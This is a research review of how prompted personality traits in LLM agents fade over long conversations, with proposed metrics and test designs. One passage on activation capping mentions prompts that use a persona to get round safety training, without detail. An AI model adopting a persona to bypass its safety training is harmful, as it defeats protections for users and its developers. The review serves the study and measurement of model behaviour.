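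In the free conversations, observer ratings of the high-intensity persona fell from 16.0 to 13.4 and then 12.0. In the scripted ones, they were 18.2, 18.2 and 18.1. Ratings of the moderate persona fell by 2.8 points in the free conversations and 0.1 in the scripted ones. The high-intensity persona's self-reports barely changed in either type of conversation.

Agents could therefore still produce the persona in the ninth turn when a question invited it, so the instruction was still working. This supports the idea that fewer opportunities to show the persona caused at least part of the decline. The judges' agreement also fell from 0.80 to 0.63 in the free conversations but only from 0.87 to 0.84 in the scripted ones, as expected if the free conversations gave the judges less and less evidence.

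In the scripted condition, however, the persona prompt also included an instruction to answer consistently with the agent's ADHD symptoms, so either the questions or this instruction could have kept the ratings up. The questions also resembled a symptom interview, asking about the agent's inner experience during a lecture and its difficulties in working with others. Even agents with no persona averaged about 7.6 in the scripted conversations, compared with 2.8 in the free ones. The high-intensity persona scored about 11 points above those agents in both conditions.

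The follow-up also adds less independent evidence than its 3,952 conversations suggest. Its school and scripted conversations are new, but its results for agents describing a workday partly overlap with those in the earlier paper. The five model families that appear in both papers have identical scores for single workday narratives and matching averages for free workday conversations, so these appear to be the same data. If so, the first paper's 18 turns were nine messages from the partner and nine replies, which this report counts as nine turns. The two papers also name different versions of some models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one and Claude Opus 4.5 in the other, and differ on how much of the conversation the judges read.

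### The same questions after a hundred rounds

Asking the same questions at every checkpoint is another way to keep the opportunities constant. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, did this with seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. The models played eight fictional characters, such as HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. The dialogues consisted either of interview questions about the character or of requests that real users had sent to chat models, such as asking for a four-day plan for Lyon or a shortbread recipe.

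The researchers cut each dialogue at ten evenly spaced points, from beginning to end, and followed each shortened version with the same test questions. One set was a Big Five interview that the model answered in its own words. A judge model scored the answers, and the researchers compared the scores with the character's established profile and with the same model's scores without a character.

As the dialogues grew longer, the Big Five scores moved away from the character's profile and towards those of the model without a character. The shift was larger after ordinary requests than after questions about the character. The judge also rated each reply for the character's knowledge, speaking style and consistency. All three ratings declined, again more when the user had tasks to complete. The longest dialogues were well within the length each model could process, so the character description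 was still in the model's input.

Fewer opportunities to show a trait can't explain this result, because the interview questions were the same at every point. The result also differs from the ADHD studies, where self-descriptions hardly changed. Here the dialogues were about ten times as long, several of the models were small, and the prompt described a character whose traits the model had to infer. For example, an agent told that it is the vampire Lestat has to work out how conscientious he would be, whereas an agent told that it "frequently" loses focus can find most of its answers in the prompt.

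These measurements have limits. An interview about personality is still closer to a self-report than to an ordinary reply. The judge scored ordinary replies on how faithful they were to a particular character, so it had to be given the character's identity. One of the researchers checked 250 of the judge's ratings and agreed with them fairly well (a kappa of 0.65).

Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, rated the largest number of ordinary replies. They had DeepSeek-V3 write 100 scripts of 100 user messages each, on entertainment, finance, medicine and mental health. DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered every script three times: once in their default style, once prompted to be sarcastic, and once prompted to be cold and impersonal. An LLM judge scored all 90,000 replies for qualities such as empathic language and negative emotion.

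Both prompted styles drifted back towards the default. The user's messages were identical in all three conditions, so the cold agent and the default agent got the same change of topic at turn 60, and the difference between them still shows the effect of the prompt. The drawback is that the user never reacts to what the agent says, so a sarcastic reply gets the same next message as a kind one. Coldness and sarcasm overlap with low agreeableness, but the researchers didn't prompt for or rate any Big Five trait.

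### What exists for the Big Five

No published study appears to have set agents high and low on a Big Five trait and had raters who couldn't see the prompt score their ordinary replies at several points in a long conversation. The main experiments on Big Five traits in dialogue give one score for the whole conversation. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, the judge received all ten turns at once, and Cho and colleagues collected 984 human evaluations of complete dialogues. Raters could easily score the opening and closing turns of such dialogues separately, although ten turns is a short conversation.

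*Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts* (2025) comes closest to measuring change within a dialogue. It compared the first nine turns with the final one, reported a cosine similarity of 0.999 for three small models, and concluded that the traits persisted. If that figure compares two sets of five trait scores, it rules out a large change. If an agent scored 3 on four traits and fell from 5 to 4 on the fifth, the similarity would be 0.994, but a fall from 5 to 4.5 would give about 0.999. A half-point change could therefore go unnoticed, though it is larger than some of the high-low gaps that users perceived in GPT-4o chatbots. A model that ignored its prompt and kept its default style throughout would also have a similarity close to 1.

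In an older experiment, *LLM Agents in Interaction* (2024), Ivar Frisch and Mario Giulianelli prompted GPT-3.5 Turbo with one of two Big Five profiles. "Creative" agents were extraverted, agreeable, conscientious, neurotic and open, and "analytical" agents were the opposite on every trait. The agents took the BFI, wrote a personal story and took the BFI again. Some wrote alone, and others wrote after reading a story by an agent with the other profile.

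When the agents wrote alone, a simple classifier could tell the two profiles apart by the kinds of words they used in 98.5 per cent of cases. After the agents had read each other's stories, this fell to 66 per cent. The creative agents changed their vocabulary more. But an agent that continues another's story also takes over its subject, and a sad story tends to contain sad words whatever the writer's personality.

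The questionnaire results showed the opposite pattern. Creative agents answered consistently before and after writing, while analytical agents' scores rose on all five traits, and more so after writing alone than after reading a partner's story. Self-reports are evidently not always stable, at least in a model from 2023 with a one-sentence prompt. The experiment is a very small test of conversation, since each agent read one text and wrote one.

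A prompted trait can become easier to see as a conversation goes on. *PsyPlay* (2025) describes an agent called Larry, prompted to be slightly agreeable, who first discussed a couple's practical problem and only later turned to how both partners were feeling. In another dialogue, an agent called Edward admitted to being nervous in the first two turns, then became calm and positive after talking to a highly conscientious partner. These are two selected examples, but they show why a late rating needs a comparison. Edward may have lost his prompted neuroticism, or he may have behaved as a nervous person would after being reassured.

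The ADHD results are the best guide to what repeated blind ratings of a Big Five trait might show, but they may not generalize. Unfinished projects and missed deadlines resemble low conscientiousness, so that trait is the most likely to show a similar pattern. However, observers of the ADHD agents mostly read accounts of forgetting and distraction, which an agent can give only when talking about its own life. Talkativeness can show in any reply, including one about a tenancy deposit, so it might persist better over a conversation. It might also fade faster, because the replies would focus on the user's problem.

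### Asking the agent during a long session

Another group of studies interrupts the conversation with a standard question. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, asked agents about their concerns, emotions and motivations before the conversation and again at later turns. A separate model converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Drift at turn *t* was

drift(*t*) = 1 − cos(*E*(first answer), *E*(answer at turn *t*)),

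where *E* is the embedding and cos is cosine similarity. A drift of 0 means that the two answers have the same meaning as far as the embedding can tell.

Drift increased gradually over the conversation for a pair of GPT-4o mini agents. The agents played people seeking advice, for example on a legal problem, with an initial emotion such as anxiety. The measure does not require a judge, but it counts every change of meaning as a failure, even though someone who has received good advice should have different concerns afterwards. A talkative agent could also change the subject completely while remaining just as talkative.

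Luo and Laban also found a more obvious failure, which they call echoing, where one agent starts to talk as if it had its partner's role. When the conversation was stored in the usual way, human annotators found echoing in 9 to 82 per cent of conversations, depending on which models were talking. An adviser that had started to talk like the client would get a strange personality rating for reasons that have little to do with its prompted trait. Conversations between two models are therefore a risky substitute for conversations with people in tests of drift.

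In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 57 much longer sessions, some with more than a thousand user turns, in which real people had worked with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. At various points, they copied the session, asked the agent an unrelated question in the copy, such as which programming language it liked best, and then discarded the copy.

A judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched the usual assistant manner. An answer that disclaimed any preferences scored 3, and one that enthusiastically chose Python scored 0. The researchers put the same questions to the model after meaningless filler text of the same length, and defined the drift gap as

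drift gap = average score after filler − average score after the real session.

A positive gap means that the content of the session, and not just its length, moved the model away from its usual manner.

On one long session, 17 of 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30 points in either direction. Among the 22 models tested at all 12 positions, the gaps ranged from −0.15 to 0.83. In an extension from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the largest gap, at 1.20, while GPT-6 had almost none. But the size of the gap depends heavily on the judge. Across all 57 sessions, the average gap was 0.165 with the main judge, but its sign differed among judges from different model families.

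The timing was clearer, as the gap was already there a tenth of the way through a session and shrank slightly afterwards. If prompted traits behave similarly, a first rating at turn 6 would miss much of the change. The ADHD studies have no rating from the start of the same conversation.

Ding and colleagues measured the default style rather than a prompted trait. Their result is relevant because the default style can also change during a conversation. If an agent prompted to be reserved becomes chattier over a long session, an unprompted agent might have done the same, and only comparing the two at the same turn would show this. Most of the models in the study were also continuing a transcript that Claude had written, so some may have been picking up Claude's manner instead of losing their own.

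### When the prompt is no longer there

A persona can only be said to drift if its prompt stays the same, but a deployed agent can lose its prompt without anyone noticing. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) investigated a personal agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5. After a series of automated checks, the agent answered its user's greeting by referring to Paul as someone else. The obvious explanation was that the repetitive checks had gradually weakened the persona.

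That explanation was wrong. The software sent the persona prompt when it started a session but left it out when it resumed one, though it kept the earlier conversation. When the prompt was missing on resumed turns, 37 of 40 test sessions failed in some way, for example by treating Paul as a third party. When the software sent the prompt every time, none of 20 sessions failed. Failures were no more likely after fifteen automated checks than after one. If the agent had first talked with a person and that conversation referred to Paul often, it stayed in character in all 20 sessions despite the missing prompt.

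Sometimes the failure continued even though the conversation seemed normal. Contradicting the agent, as the user had done in the original incident, restored normal conversation in 13 of 37 failed sessions. But when Fraile Navarro asked 18 agents that had recovered this way who was speaking, only one answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that still had their prompt. The other recovered agents said they were Claude, and some added that Paul was just the name of the bot.

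These experiments cover one model and one piece of software, and they test a name and an identity rather than a trait. Still, the same fault would affect a tenancy adviser prompted to be talkative. If a user closed the conversation and came back the next day, and the adviser then replied in four numbered steps, the replies alone would not show whether the trait had faded or the software had stopped sending the instruction. A developer can find out by checking the text the model received.

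## Evidence on why expression fades

A trait could fade for at least four reasons even if the software still sends the personality prompt. Each explanation predicts something different about the tenant's talkative adviser.

| Possible cause | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| The prompt loses weight as text accumulates | The adviser becomes less talkative whatever the subject, and recovers when the developer repeats the prompt |
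| The model returns to its default style | A talkative adviser becomes quieter and a silent one becomes chattier, until both sound like the unprompted model |
| The model adapts to its partner | A curt tenant makes the adviser curt, and a chatty tenant keeps it chatty |
| The topic stops calling for the trait | The adviser is talkative again as soon as the tenant asks something that invites it, without any reminder |

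These causes can work together, and the first two are especially hard to separate because a model that gives its prompt less weight presumably falls back on its default. When the software left the prompt out altogether, Fraile Navarro's agent often went back to calling itself Claude.

### Attention to the system prompt

A language model chooses each token using a mechanism called attention, which gives every earlier token a weight. A model has many attention heads, each with its own set of weights that add up to 1. In each head, the system prompt therefore shares that total with everything written since.

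In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether instructions fade as the prompt becomes a smaller share of the conversation. They gave two copies of a model their own instructions, such as "Always reply in French", and had them talk for eight rounds. To check a copy at a given round, they replaced the other copy's message with a test question. A short program, such as a language detector for the French instruction, then scored the answer from 0 to 1. The 100 instructions also covered characters to play, answer formats and facts to remember, so most had little to do with personality.

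In a test of 200 conversations, Llama 2-Chat 70B followed its instructions less and less as each conversation went on. GPT-3.5 Turbo did better, but its adherence still fell by about 10 per cent. Both models date from 2023. A change of topic can't easily explain the decline, because the researchers chose the test question in advance and could ask it at any round.

They then measured the share of attention that went to the system prompt,

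π(*t*) = sum of the weights on the prompt's tokens when the model writes token *t*.

In Llama 2 7B, the share of attention on the prompt stayed roughly level while the agent wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one reply to the next. Evenly spread attention would have made the share shrink with every new token, whoever wrote it. Li and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation based on a simplified network, in which the agent's own words stay close to the prompt in the model's internal space, while the partner's words can add new directions that dilute the prompt's effect.

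Attention and obedience declined together, but the researchers acknowledge that this does not prove one caused the other. The published attention curve also comes from a single attention head in a model a tenth the size of the one that drifted.

A stronger test is to restore the attention and see whether the model follows the instruction more closely. The researchers' method, split-softmax, raises the system prompt's share of attention from π to π*ᵏ*, where *k* is between 0 and 1, and scales down the other weights to compensate. With *k* = 0.5, a share of 0.10 becomes 0.32. Split-softmax made Llama 2-Chat 70B follow its instructions more closely, and so did repeating the system prompt before the user's messages. Repetition worked better in later rounds and split-softmax in earlier ones. Strengthening either method lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test. The improvement in following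 instructions fits the attention explanation, but making an instruction more prominent could also offset a decline that had some other cause.

The same experiment produced evidence that agents adapt to their partners. When the researchers asked an agent the question used to test its partner, its answers followed the partner's instruction more closely as the conversation went on. For example, an agent told to reply in French could start to sound cheerful if its partner had been told to be joyful.

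### Towards the default and away from it

The best evidence that agents drift back towards their default manner comes from Reani and colleagues. Their sarcastic agents became less hostile, especially on DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini, and their cold agents became warmer on all three models, even though the scripted user never objected to either manner.

However, both prompts asked for something less friendly than the default, so the result could mean either that agents return to the default or that models become friendlier over a long conversation. Testing an agent prompted to be warmer than the default would separate the two explanations, because it should become less warm only if agents return to the default.

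Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default style inside the model. They used three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model played 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester or a ghost, and answered 240 questions under five different prompts per role. For each role, the researchers averaged the model's activations, the numbers that represent its internal state as it writes. They did the same for answers in the default style, then calculated

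Assistant Axis = average default activation − average activation across the roles.

The result is a direction in the model's internal space. The further the model's state lies along it during a reply, the more closely that state resembles the default assistant's. The default assistant resembled traits such as "calm", "methodical" and "conscientious" in Gemma, and was least like traits such as "flippant" and "impulsive" in Qwen.

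The researchers also pushed two base models, which had not been trained as assistants, towards the assistant end. Both then described themselves more often in agreeable terms, such as "friendly" and "helpful". Gemma's self-descriptions also became less anxious and outgoing. The default persona therefore has a recognisable Big Five profile, which a prompt for low agreeableness or high neuroticism has to counteract.

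Lu and colleagues studied drift by having other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to their default while helping with code or writing. They moved away from it when a user talked about emotional problems or questioned them about their own nature.

The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A model's position therefore seems to depend more on what the user has just said than on where the model was before. This favours the topic explanation over a slow loss of the prompt, although each message also reflects the conversation that led up to it.

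These models had no system prompt, so the experiment measured how far they moved away from the default assistant. A model prompted to show a trait may instead drift towards that default, losing the trait. Practical messages, such as how-to questions and requests for a checklist, kept the models at the assistant end. A tenant's questions about the small claims court are similar, so they might pull a flippant or anxious adviser back to the default, though Lu and colleagues did not test this.

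They did test a way of keeping a model near the default, called activation capping. While the model writes, it changes the activation *h* to

*h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0),

where *v* is the axis, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the model's current position on it and τ is the lowest position allowed. If the model is above τ, nothing changes. If it falls below, the formula moves it back up to τ. The researchers tested the method on prompts that use a persona to get round safety training. With the best settings for Qwen and Llama, harmful responses fell by nearly 60 per cent and scores on four tests of general ability held up.

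A cap at the assistant's usual position would hold the model in the wrong place for most prompted traits. For example, it would tend to make a flippant adviser less flippant. A developer would instead need to hold the model at a point along the trait's own direction, and this kind of steering can make dialogue less natural.

### When both speakers are models

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) studied adaptation directly by changing an agent's partner. They had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, either with a copy of themselves or with a different model. They converted each reply into an embedding and removed the part that reflected the topic.

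When a model talked to a copy of itself, the conversation tended to end in a region specific to that model, which the researchers call an attractor. The pattern also appeared when neither agent had a side to defend, so the debate roles alone don't explain it.

With a different partner, models usually moved part of the way towards the partner's region. The researchers measured this as

pull = (*m* − *a*) · (*b* − *a*) / |*b* − *a*|²,

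where *a* is the model's endpoint with a copy of itself, *b* is the partner's endpoint with its own copy, and *m* is where the model ended when the two talked to each other. A pull of 0 means no movement towards the partner, and 1 means that the model moved the full distance in that direction. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.27. There was also a lot of movement in other directions, so the partner explains only part of where a model ends up.

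Some of the partner's manner carried over too. A judge model found that Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and that other models did this more when talking with Haiku than with copies of themselves. How much of a prompted trait an agent loses to its partner may therefore depend heavily on which model the agent runs on.

An assigned side in the debates resembles a prompted trait, since the instruction stayed in the system prompt throughout. After each turn, the agents rated their own position on a questionnaire. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutral whichever side they were assigned, while Grok 4.1 remained strongly supportive. A return to the default would move agents to the middle from both sides, but so would adaptation, since each agent's opponent was arguing the other side.

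### Repeating the persona

The most informative recent experiment, in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026), tests how interventions in the conversation affect the persona. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B played students with high or moderate levels of ADHD. Each student told a friend, played by DeepSeek, about the school day. The researchers ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns (messages) each, 14 of them by the student.

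At seven checkpoints, one after every four messages, all four models rated those four messages on 18 ADHD symptoms without seeing the persona prompt. They scored each symptom from 0 to 3, for a maximum total of 54.

The researchers compared six conditions. In one, they did not intervene. In two others, they intervened after checkpoints 2, 4 and 6, repeating the full persona prompt in one and giving a two-sentence reminder to follow it in the other. Two more conditions used the same texts, but only when the score had moved about 4.3 points from its level at the first checkpoint. In the last condition, DeepSeek responded to the same trigger by writing a tailored instruction of two to four sentences, based on the recent messages and the symptom ratings. Each intervention stayed in the conversation for only one of the agent's replies.

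| Condition | First checkpoint | Last checkpoint | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Full persona, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona, when triggered | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder, when triggered | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Tailored instruction, when triggered | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

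The decline without intervention was much steeper than the 3.5 points out of 36 that Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues found for their high-intensity persona. The last column covers only the period after the second checkpoint, when the interventions could begin to work. From the first checkpoint to the last, agents with the tailored instruction lost 7.7 points, 61 per cent less than the 19.9 points lost by agents without intervention.

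Intervening only when the score dropped had no clear overall advantage over intervening on a fixed schedule. It also led to more interventions. Agents typically received four repetitions of the persona or five short reminders, compared with three on the fixed schedule. A stricter trigger might have given a different result. Leins and colleagues also point out that a trigger can respond only after the persona has faded.

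Repeating the persona gave the model no new information but still helped, which suggests that the original prompt had lost some influence. On the fixed schedule, scores rose by an average of 0.8 points between checkpoints when the researchers had repeated the persona and fell by an average of 5.2 points when they had not. The second figure includes the steep early decline before any intervention, which exaggerates the contrast.

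However, lost influence is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In a follow-up, other agents received the full persona again after every checkpoint from the second to the sixth, yet their average score still fell from 26.3 to 13.6. Only the first of the student's two replies in each rated passage had a fresh copy of the persona, but that probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

The tailored instruction suggests what that cause might be. It specified which symptoms the agent should show in the situation the two friends were discussing, so the agent did not have to find a chance to express the persona by itself. This fits the topic explanation, in which the model still has the description but has few reasons to use it in the conversation.

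In the earlier ADHD experiment, either the scripted questions or an instruction to answer consistently with the symptoms could have kept the ratings level. Leins and colleagues' prompt contained a very similar instruction, but the scores still fell sharply. The scripted questions therefore seem the more likely reason, although the two experiments used different versions of the models.

Expression may have faded because the agents returned to their default behavior, adapted to their partner, or both. The experiment had no unprompted agents for comparison, and every student talked to the same kind of attentive friend, who had no ADHD persona. Making some of the friends restless and forgetful too would have separated the causes better.

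### Correcting the score instead of the persona

The result for the tailored instruction has a more basic problem. DeepSeek wrote the instruction from a table of the 18 symptoms that gave each one's latest rating and its rating at the first checkpoint, which was the target. The judges then scored the next messages on the same symptoms. If the rating for restlessness had fallen, DeepSeek could tell the student to mention being restless, and that rating would rise whether or not the student had become more convincing overall.

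Leins and colleagues acknowledge this. Part of the 87 per cent may therefore be specific to the scale. They could have checked by writing the instructions from nine of the symptoms and scoring the other nine, or by having people compare the transcripts. DeepSeek was also one of the four judges. The target was the agent's own early behaviour, so the method would preserve a persona that was wrong from the start. Repeating the persona had a smaller effect, 35 to 38 per cent, but that result is more trustworthy because the ratings did not influence the repeated text.

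The same question applies to training a model to stay in character. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3 8B played a chat partner with a life story, a student with a preferred way of learning, or a patient in therapy. A larger Llama model judged every line by itself and decided whether it contradicted the persona. The consistency score was

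*C* = (1/*T*) × [*J*(*P*, *r*₁) + … + *J*(*P*, *r_T*)],

where *P* is the persona, *r*₁ to *r_T* are the agent's lines, and *J* is 1 if the line is consistent and 0 if it is not. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more of a reward, with this judgement as the reward.

| Role | Before training, 10 lines | Before training, 60 lines | After training, 10 lines | After training, 60 lines |
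|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Student | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Patient | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

Before training, only the patient was clearly less consistent in longer conversations. Length alone doesn't easily explain this, because the chat partner's score rose in longer conversations. A depressed patient is far from a cheerful default style and is talking to someone who is trying to help, so the model could be returning to its default or adapting to the other speaker. After training, the patient's score at 60 lines rose from 0.57 to 0.88, even though the persona description was just as far back in the conversation. If the gain is real, a model can learn to keep using a prompt from much earlier in a conversation.

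But Abdulhai and colleagues used the same score from the same judge as both the reward and the main measure of success. They defined two other measures, one for contradictions between an agent's own lines and one for its answers to questions about the persona, but they report the trained models' gains only on the rewarded score. They also had people rate a small sample of the trained models' lines, and they say the ratings supported the improvement.

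An agent can also score well by never contradicting its persona, even if it doesn't express the persona at all. In one published conversation, an agent playing a community worker from West Virginia thanks her partner for sharing a passion for nature. The judge marked the line as consistent, though almost anyone could have written it. The tenancy adviser's four numbered steps might pass too, because they don't contradict the adviser's being talkative.

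The judge can also penalise believable change. A patient called Henry, who hides his feelings behind jokes, eventually admits to his therapist that he is afraid of being exposed. The judge marked this as out of character, though someone in therapy might admit such a fear after several patient questions. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may discourage such changes. In a separate check, GPT-4o mini gave the trained patients only 40 per cent for adaptivity, but without a score for the untrained model, this doesn't show whether training made them more rigid.

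## What a free-form personality test needs to measure

A rating of the tenancy adviser's replies depends on the personality prompt, the topic, the model's default style, the point in the conversation and the judge. To isolate the prompt's effect, a researcher needs agents that run on the same model, answer comparable messages and differ only in their instructions. The researcher can then describe that effect with six quantities, all calculated from ratings of ordinary replies.

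### Six quantities

In the table, *H*, *L* and *U* are the average observer ratings of agents prompted to be high in a trait, agents prompted to be low in it, and agents with no prompted personality. The high-low gap is *G* = *H* − *L*.

| Quantity | Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | *b* = Σ(*x* − x̄)(*y* − ȳ) / Σ(*x* − x̄)² | Rating points gained for each step up in target level |
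| Effect on other traits | *M*(*j*, *k*) = rating of trait *k* when trait *j* is high − rating of trait *k* when trait *j* is low | Whether a prompt for one trait also changes the others |
| Change between settings | *G*(setting B) − *G*(setting A) | How much of the gap a new role or task removes |
| Change over turns | *G*(late) − *G*(early) | How much the gap narrows during a conversation |
| Distance from the default style | *H* − *U* and *U* − *L* | How far each prompt moves the agent from its usual manner |
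| Cost in naturalness | naturalness of unprompted agents − naturalness of prompted agents | How much more awkward the prompt makes the replies |

For the slope, *x* is an agent's target level, *y* is its expressed trait, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. If both use a 1-to-5 scale, a slope of 1 means each step in the target raises the rating by one point, and a slope of 0 means the target has no effect on the rating. With only two target levels, the slope is the gap divided by the distance between the targets. Adding intermediate levels shows whether "a bit talkative" falls between "silent" and "extremely talkative".

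A correlation can't replace the slope, because it can be perfect even when the ratings barely change. In *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) had models play users inferred from short chats, and compared each persona's questionnaire scores with a judge's scores for its open answers. They calculated both the correlation and a concordance coefficient, which also falls when the two sets of scores differ in their average or spread. For respectfulness in one dataset, the correlation was 0.79 but the concordance was 0.43.

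A five-by-five table can show the effects on other traits, with a row for each trait the researcher prompts and a column for each trait the raters score. The diagonal contains the high-low gaps for the prompted traits themselves. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the extraversion row is 0.5 for openness, −0.1 for conscientiousness, 2.3 for extraversion, 0.9 for agreeableness and −0.4 for neuroticism. The prompt then changed agreeableness 39 per cent as much as extraversion, so some users might describe the agent as friendly instead of talkative.

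Small effects on other traits are not a concern, since people also tend to see a sociable person as warm. But if the largest number in a row is off the diagonal, the prompt has mainly produced a different trait from the intended one. The judge may cause some of the overlap, because LLM judges are poor at telling neighbouring traits apart. Zhang and colleagues checked whether scores for the same trait from different methods agreed better with each other than with scores for other traits. The same-trait scores agreed better in only 63 to 75 per cent of comparisons, depending on the dataset.

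The gap is the sum of the two distances from the default style, so comparing those distances shows which prompt produced it. A developer who wants a kind tutor needs a large *H* − *U* for agreeableness, and a large gap that comes entirely from the rude agents doesn't help.

The test should measure naturalness as well as the gap because a method can increase one while reducing the other, as steering vectors did in the dialogues that Cho and colleagues tested. Subtracting the prompted agents' naturalness score from the unprompted agents' score leaves out any awkwardness that the model shows without a personality prompt. Different raters should score naturalness and the trait, so that an opinion about one doesn't influence the score for the other.

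### A worked example

In this invented example, a researcher prompts equal numbers of agents to be high in extraversion, low in it, or neither. Raters score the agents' replies at three checkpoints, and the agents take an extraversion questionnaire at each one.

| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-extraversion agents | 4.3 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Unprompted agents | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Low-extraversion agents | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
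| High-low gap | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Average of all agents | 3.17 | 3.13 | 3.13 |
| High-low gap on the questionnaire | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

The gap falls by 57 per cent, from 2.3 to 1.0 points. If the target levels were 1 and 5, the slope falls from 0.58 to 0.25.

The average of all agents barely moves because the high group loses 0.7 points while the low group gains 0.6. A researcher who plotted only the average would conclude that personality was stable. The questionnaire would seem to confirm this, because the agents can still read their prompts when they answer it.

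Tracking the average can also make the prompt's effect seem to fade when it hasn't. Suppose the conversation turns to filing deadlines and every agent's rating falls by half a point, to 3.8, 2.7 and 1.5. The average drops from 3.17 to 2.67, but the gap between the high and low groups is still 2.3, so the prompt makes as much difference as before. Tracking only the high group would be just as misleading, since its rating falls from 4.3 to 3.8.

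The unprompted agents help to explain the original decline. The high group's distance from them shrinks from 1.1 to 0.4 points and the low group's from 1.2 to 0.6, as expected if the model is returning to its default style. A moderately talkative user could also pull both groups towards the middle, so the researcher would have to vary the user's manner to rule that out.

### Design choices and the errors they prevent

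| Design choice | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Raters don't see the personality prompt | A rater finds the trait because the prompt names it |
| High, low and unprompted agents get the same messages | The default style or a change of topic looks like an effect of the prompt |
| Some topics invite the trait and others don't | A missing opportunity looks like a lost trait, or a trait that shows only in small talk looks robust |
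| "Not shown" and "contradicted" are separate scores | A bland agent and an erratic one get the same average |
| Raters score separate segments of the conversation | Early replies keep late scores up |
| Agents take questionnaires in a copy of the conversation | An agent's answers influence its later replies |
| People rate a sample of the segments | A bias that LLM judges share goes unnoticed |

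*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) used 20 user messages that "invite but do not require" the behaviour of interest. To test talkativeness, a tenant's message could mention that the flat was their first home, which gives the adviser something to chat about. A request for the deadline to file a claim gives the adviser much less.

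Each kind of message should come early in some conversations and late in others, or the researcher can't separate the effect of the topic from the effect of the turn number. If the gap late in the conversation is small only when the tenant asks about deadlines, the agent probably lacks opportunities to show the trait. If the gap is small after both kinds of message, the prompt may be losing its influence.

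Fixed messages make the checkpoints comparable, but a fully scripted user never reacts to the agent. A simulated user could respond freely between checkpoints and send the fixed messages only at the checkpoints.

Raters can distinguish "not shown" from "contradicted" without knowing the prompt. They mark each reply as showing signs of high extraversion, low extraversion, or both, or as showing no clear sign. The researcher then compares each label with the level the prompt asked for. PRISM also separates indeterminate replies from contradictory ones, but its judge has to know the target profile.

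An average score can't distinguish a bland agent from an inconsistent one. Ten bland replies average 3 on a five-point scale, and so do five very lively replies mixed with five very terse ones. The bland agent may need a stronger prompt or a more suitable topic. The inconsistent agent already expresses the trait strongly in some replies, so strengthening its prompt might not help.

Zhang and colleagues tell their judge to ignore vivid writing and length, and to look for evidence against a high score before settling on one in the middle. This is sensible for most traits, but length is part of being talkative. LLM judges may also rely on length too much. Contreras found that LLM judges' ratings of a model's verbosity correlated with its word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. A researcher testing extraversion should therefore report word counts separately and check whether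 the gap in scores remains among replies of similar length.

*Segments.* A judge who reads the whole transcript at the last checkpoint also rereads the early replies. If the judge's score were the average of everything so far, the gap in the worked example would appear to fall from 2.3 to 1.63, a loss of 29 per cent instead of 57. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues had judges rate the accumulated turns at each checkpoint in the 18-turn ADHD conversations, so the persona may have faded more than the published ratings suggest. Raters may need the preceding messages to understand a segment, but they should score only that segment and should receive the segments in random order, without turn numbers.

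Kocielnik and colleagues found that self-report questions can cause priming. The questions about concerns and emotions that Luo and Laban used to measure drift could have the same effect, so the agent should answer both kinds in a copy of the conversation.

### What more judges can and cannot fix

Averaging several judges' scores removes some of their individual errors. In the ADHD experiment, a single judge's reliability at the last checkpoint was 0.69. By the Spearman-Brown formula, *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), the average of three such judges would have a reliability of (3 × 0.69) / (1 + 2 × 0.69) = 0.87. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for the single-judge figure ran from 0.32 to 0.84, so the reliability of three judges could be from about 0.59 to 0.94.

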